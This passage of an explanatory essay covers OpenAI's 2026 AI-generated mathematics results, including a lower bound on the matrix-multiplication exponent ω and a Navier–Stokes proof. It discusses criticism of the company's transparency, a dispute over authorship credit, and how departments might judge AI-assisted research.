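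Even for the October bound on ω, the single-prompt account is uncertain. "Most" allows for exceptions, and the 9/4 manuscript was the last of three on the same problem and reused a technique from the second, which suggests more than one run. The November proof relies on two companion manuscripts and comes with a quarter of a million lines of Lean code, so it too may have taken several runs. Outsiders also can't tell whether someone at OpenAI suggested the link to lists of words or the model found it unaided.

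OpenAI had disclosed much more about its unit distance proof in May. Outside mathematicians checked that proof and wrote a paper explaining it. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning and measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. The November Lean proof is better evidence that the theorem is true than a reading by experts would be. But it doesn't show how much of the work the model did alone, which someone needs to know before calling the result a milestone for AI.

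### Complaints about transparency

The best-known complaints about OpenAI's secrecy came before the exponent proof. On 5 November, the Hindustan Times wrote in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) that the company's lack of transparency was "still causing problems" two months after its first advances. The lower bound appeared 19 days later.

The day after the October release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had not described its procedure, the system's architecture or its failure rate. He wrote that such a report "would never pass peer review". He could not tell whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where a computer can check the answers.

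OpenAI's count of attempted problems partly answers the question about failures. The other questions remain open, and they apply more strongly to the November paper, which came with even less information. They affect how far anyone can generalise from the result, though not whether ω is 9/4. A model that found the argument in one attempt would be very different from one that needed thousands of attempts and a program to reject the bad ones.

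OpenAI also departed from advice it had sought. In late September, the nine-member international advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study published recommendations for AI companies. Сизов (2026), in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, lists where the October release fell short of them. The group's first request was that companies stop testing their own models on hard mathematical problems. It also asked for information on how models reached their results, but OpenAI provided this for only ten of 719 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues add that what OpenAI called "reasoning traces" for those ten were compressed summaries.

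OpenAI in effect refused the first request. It wrote that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. It said it was working to release the model responsibly and promised to update its standards in response to feedback. The advisers were polite in public. They called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*) and left mathematicians to judge how well OpenAI had followed their advice. Seven weeks later, an internal model wrote the exponent paper, which is the kind of work the group had asked companies to stop.

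### The dispute over credit

The most serious accusations concern Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems in fluid dynamics. According to Axios, Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from their work and raced ahead, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Axios does not include a response from Bubeck.

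OpenAI said that it had not accessed either mathematician's user data while working on the proof. It conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI could now see the other approach and that it appeared to differ from OpenAI's own. He confirmed that the company had started work after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. OpenAI does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize.

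Other mathematicians can check Altman's point about the approaches by comparing the two proofs. The question about training data is harder to check because only OpenAI has the records, so a researcher with an unpublished idea has to rely on the company's account of what happens to it.

No mathematician appears to have made a similar accusation about the exponent. Such an accusation would be surprising, because specialists had no approach OpenAI could have followed to prove a lower bound.

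The only complaint about the exponent paper itself came from Zamir and concerned the writing, not the mathematics. OpenAI did not respond to New Scientist's request for comment. If Zamir is right, the paper fell short of the clearer exposition OpenAI had promised in October.

### Can people keep up?

The October release prompted a more general worry. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, describes the reactions of more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". According to its headline, they will need years to make sense of the results. By publishing hundreds of manuscripts at once, the company leaves most of the checking to people who did not ask for the job, including some whose careers depended on the problems it solved.

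Yuen began an August post about OpenAI's new results with "Wow" and described "a complicated mix of feelings". The results included a problem that Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student, and that work is still among Yuen's proudest.

OpenAI responded in October by promising to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results by AI. For the exponential-time hypothesis, it arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a similar arrangement for the matrix exponent.

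People can understand some of these proofs quickly. OpenAI's paper on the exponential-time hypothesis is dated 25 October, and by the 28th Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow praised both for aiming at simplicity instead of the best possible bound. Shpilka and others also wrote expositions of the October bound on ω within weeks. Both results show that a fast algorithm exists, so an exposition can give up some speed for a shorter argument. But the November proof leaves less room for this, because a simpler argument that gave a lower bound of only 2.1 would be welcome but would not settle the value of ω.

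### What is left for people to do?

In January 2025 mathematicians were already discussing whether AI would replace them. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) takes its title from a slide at a large mathematics conference in Seattle that compared proving theorems to playing chess. In the post, Fortnow expected that AI would soon translate well-written proofs into Lean, so referees could focus on whether a theorem was worth publishing. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the exponent paper. Fortnow had imagined machines checking proofs that people had written clearly, but a machine also wrote the November proof, and at least one expert reader found it obscure.

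The change affects anyone who hires theorists. Five days before the lower bound appeared, Fortnow (2026) asked in *How Will We Judge?* how departments should assess authors whose papers AI helped to write, and whether departments would end up rewarding "good prompting and access to the pricier AI models". The usual evidence was already poor. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so a paper does not show who did what, and recommendation letters are so uniformly positive that readers have to discount them. Many letters now also seem to be AI-generated.

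Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty under which a department would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and any number of earlier ones. The department would also test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand their own papers, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. The cut-off date implies that a long list of recent theorems is no longer good evidence of ability. A candidate who had obtained something like the exponent proof from a model would get little credit unless they could explain it, and by early December very few people could have explained that proof.

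Fortnow also suggests an AI interviewer could test this understanding, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about it. He ends by asking why it took AI to make the field put quality ahead of quantity.

Disclosure rules are a weaker remedy. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to state how they used AI. *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (Gasarch, 2026) sets out four levels of AI use, from proofreading to supplying both the questions and the answers. As Gasarch understands the rules, no answer counts against a paper, which removes the reason to lie but makes it unclear what anyone should do with the information. Fortnow adds that once departments use these statements to judge people, authors will word them strategically.

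Even at Gasarch's two highest levels, a human author declares, "I have read it and take responsibility for the content." The exponent paper has no such author. OpenAI put its name on the paper but also describes the collection as raw research data. Gasarch's scheme has no level for a correct and important theorem that no named human has vouched for, and STOC's rules were not written for such a case.

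Explaining proofs might seem like a task that AI won't take over from people. In his October post on badly written proofs, Fortnow recalls how Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof of the PCP theorem (Computational Complexity). He also passes on Noam Nisan's remark that a badly written proof can lead to better understanding, because readers have to work out the details themselves. Zamir and Williams, for example, found their circuit bound in a paper that Zamir considered obfuscated.

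But AI can write explanations too. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer account of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one, which led Gasarch to ask why OpenAI had not done the same before publishing. Fortnow expects people, with or without AI, to write the simplified proofs.

People may still choose what to work on. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson the day OpenAI's proof came out that mathematics might become "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out. OpenAI had written in May that people choose the problems that matter and interpret the results. Zamir drew the same conclusion from the circuit bound in December.

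The circuit bound is weaker support for this view than it looks, because OpenAI presumably asked its model only for the value of ω. A model given the finished paper and asked for further consequences might have found the bound too.
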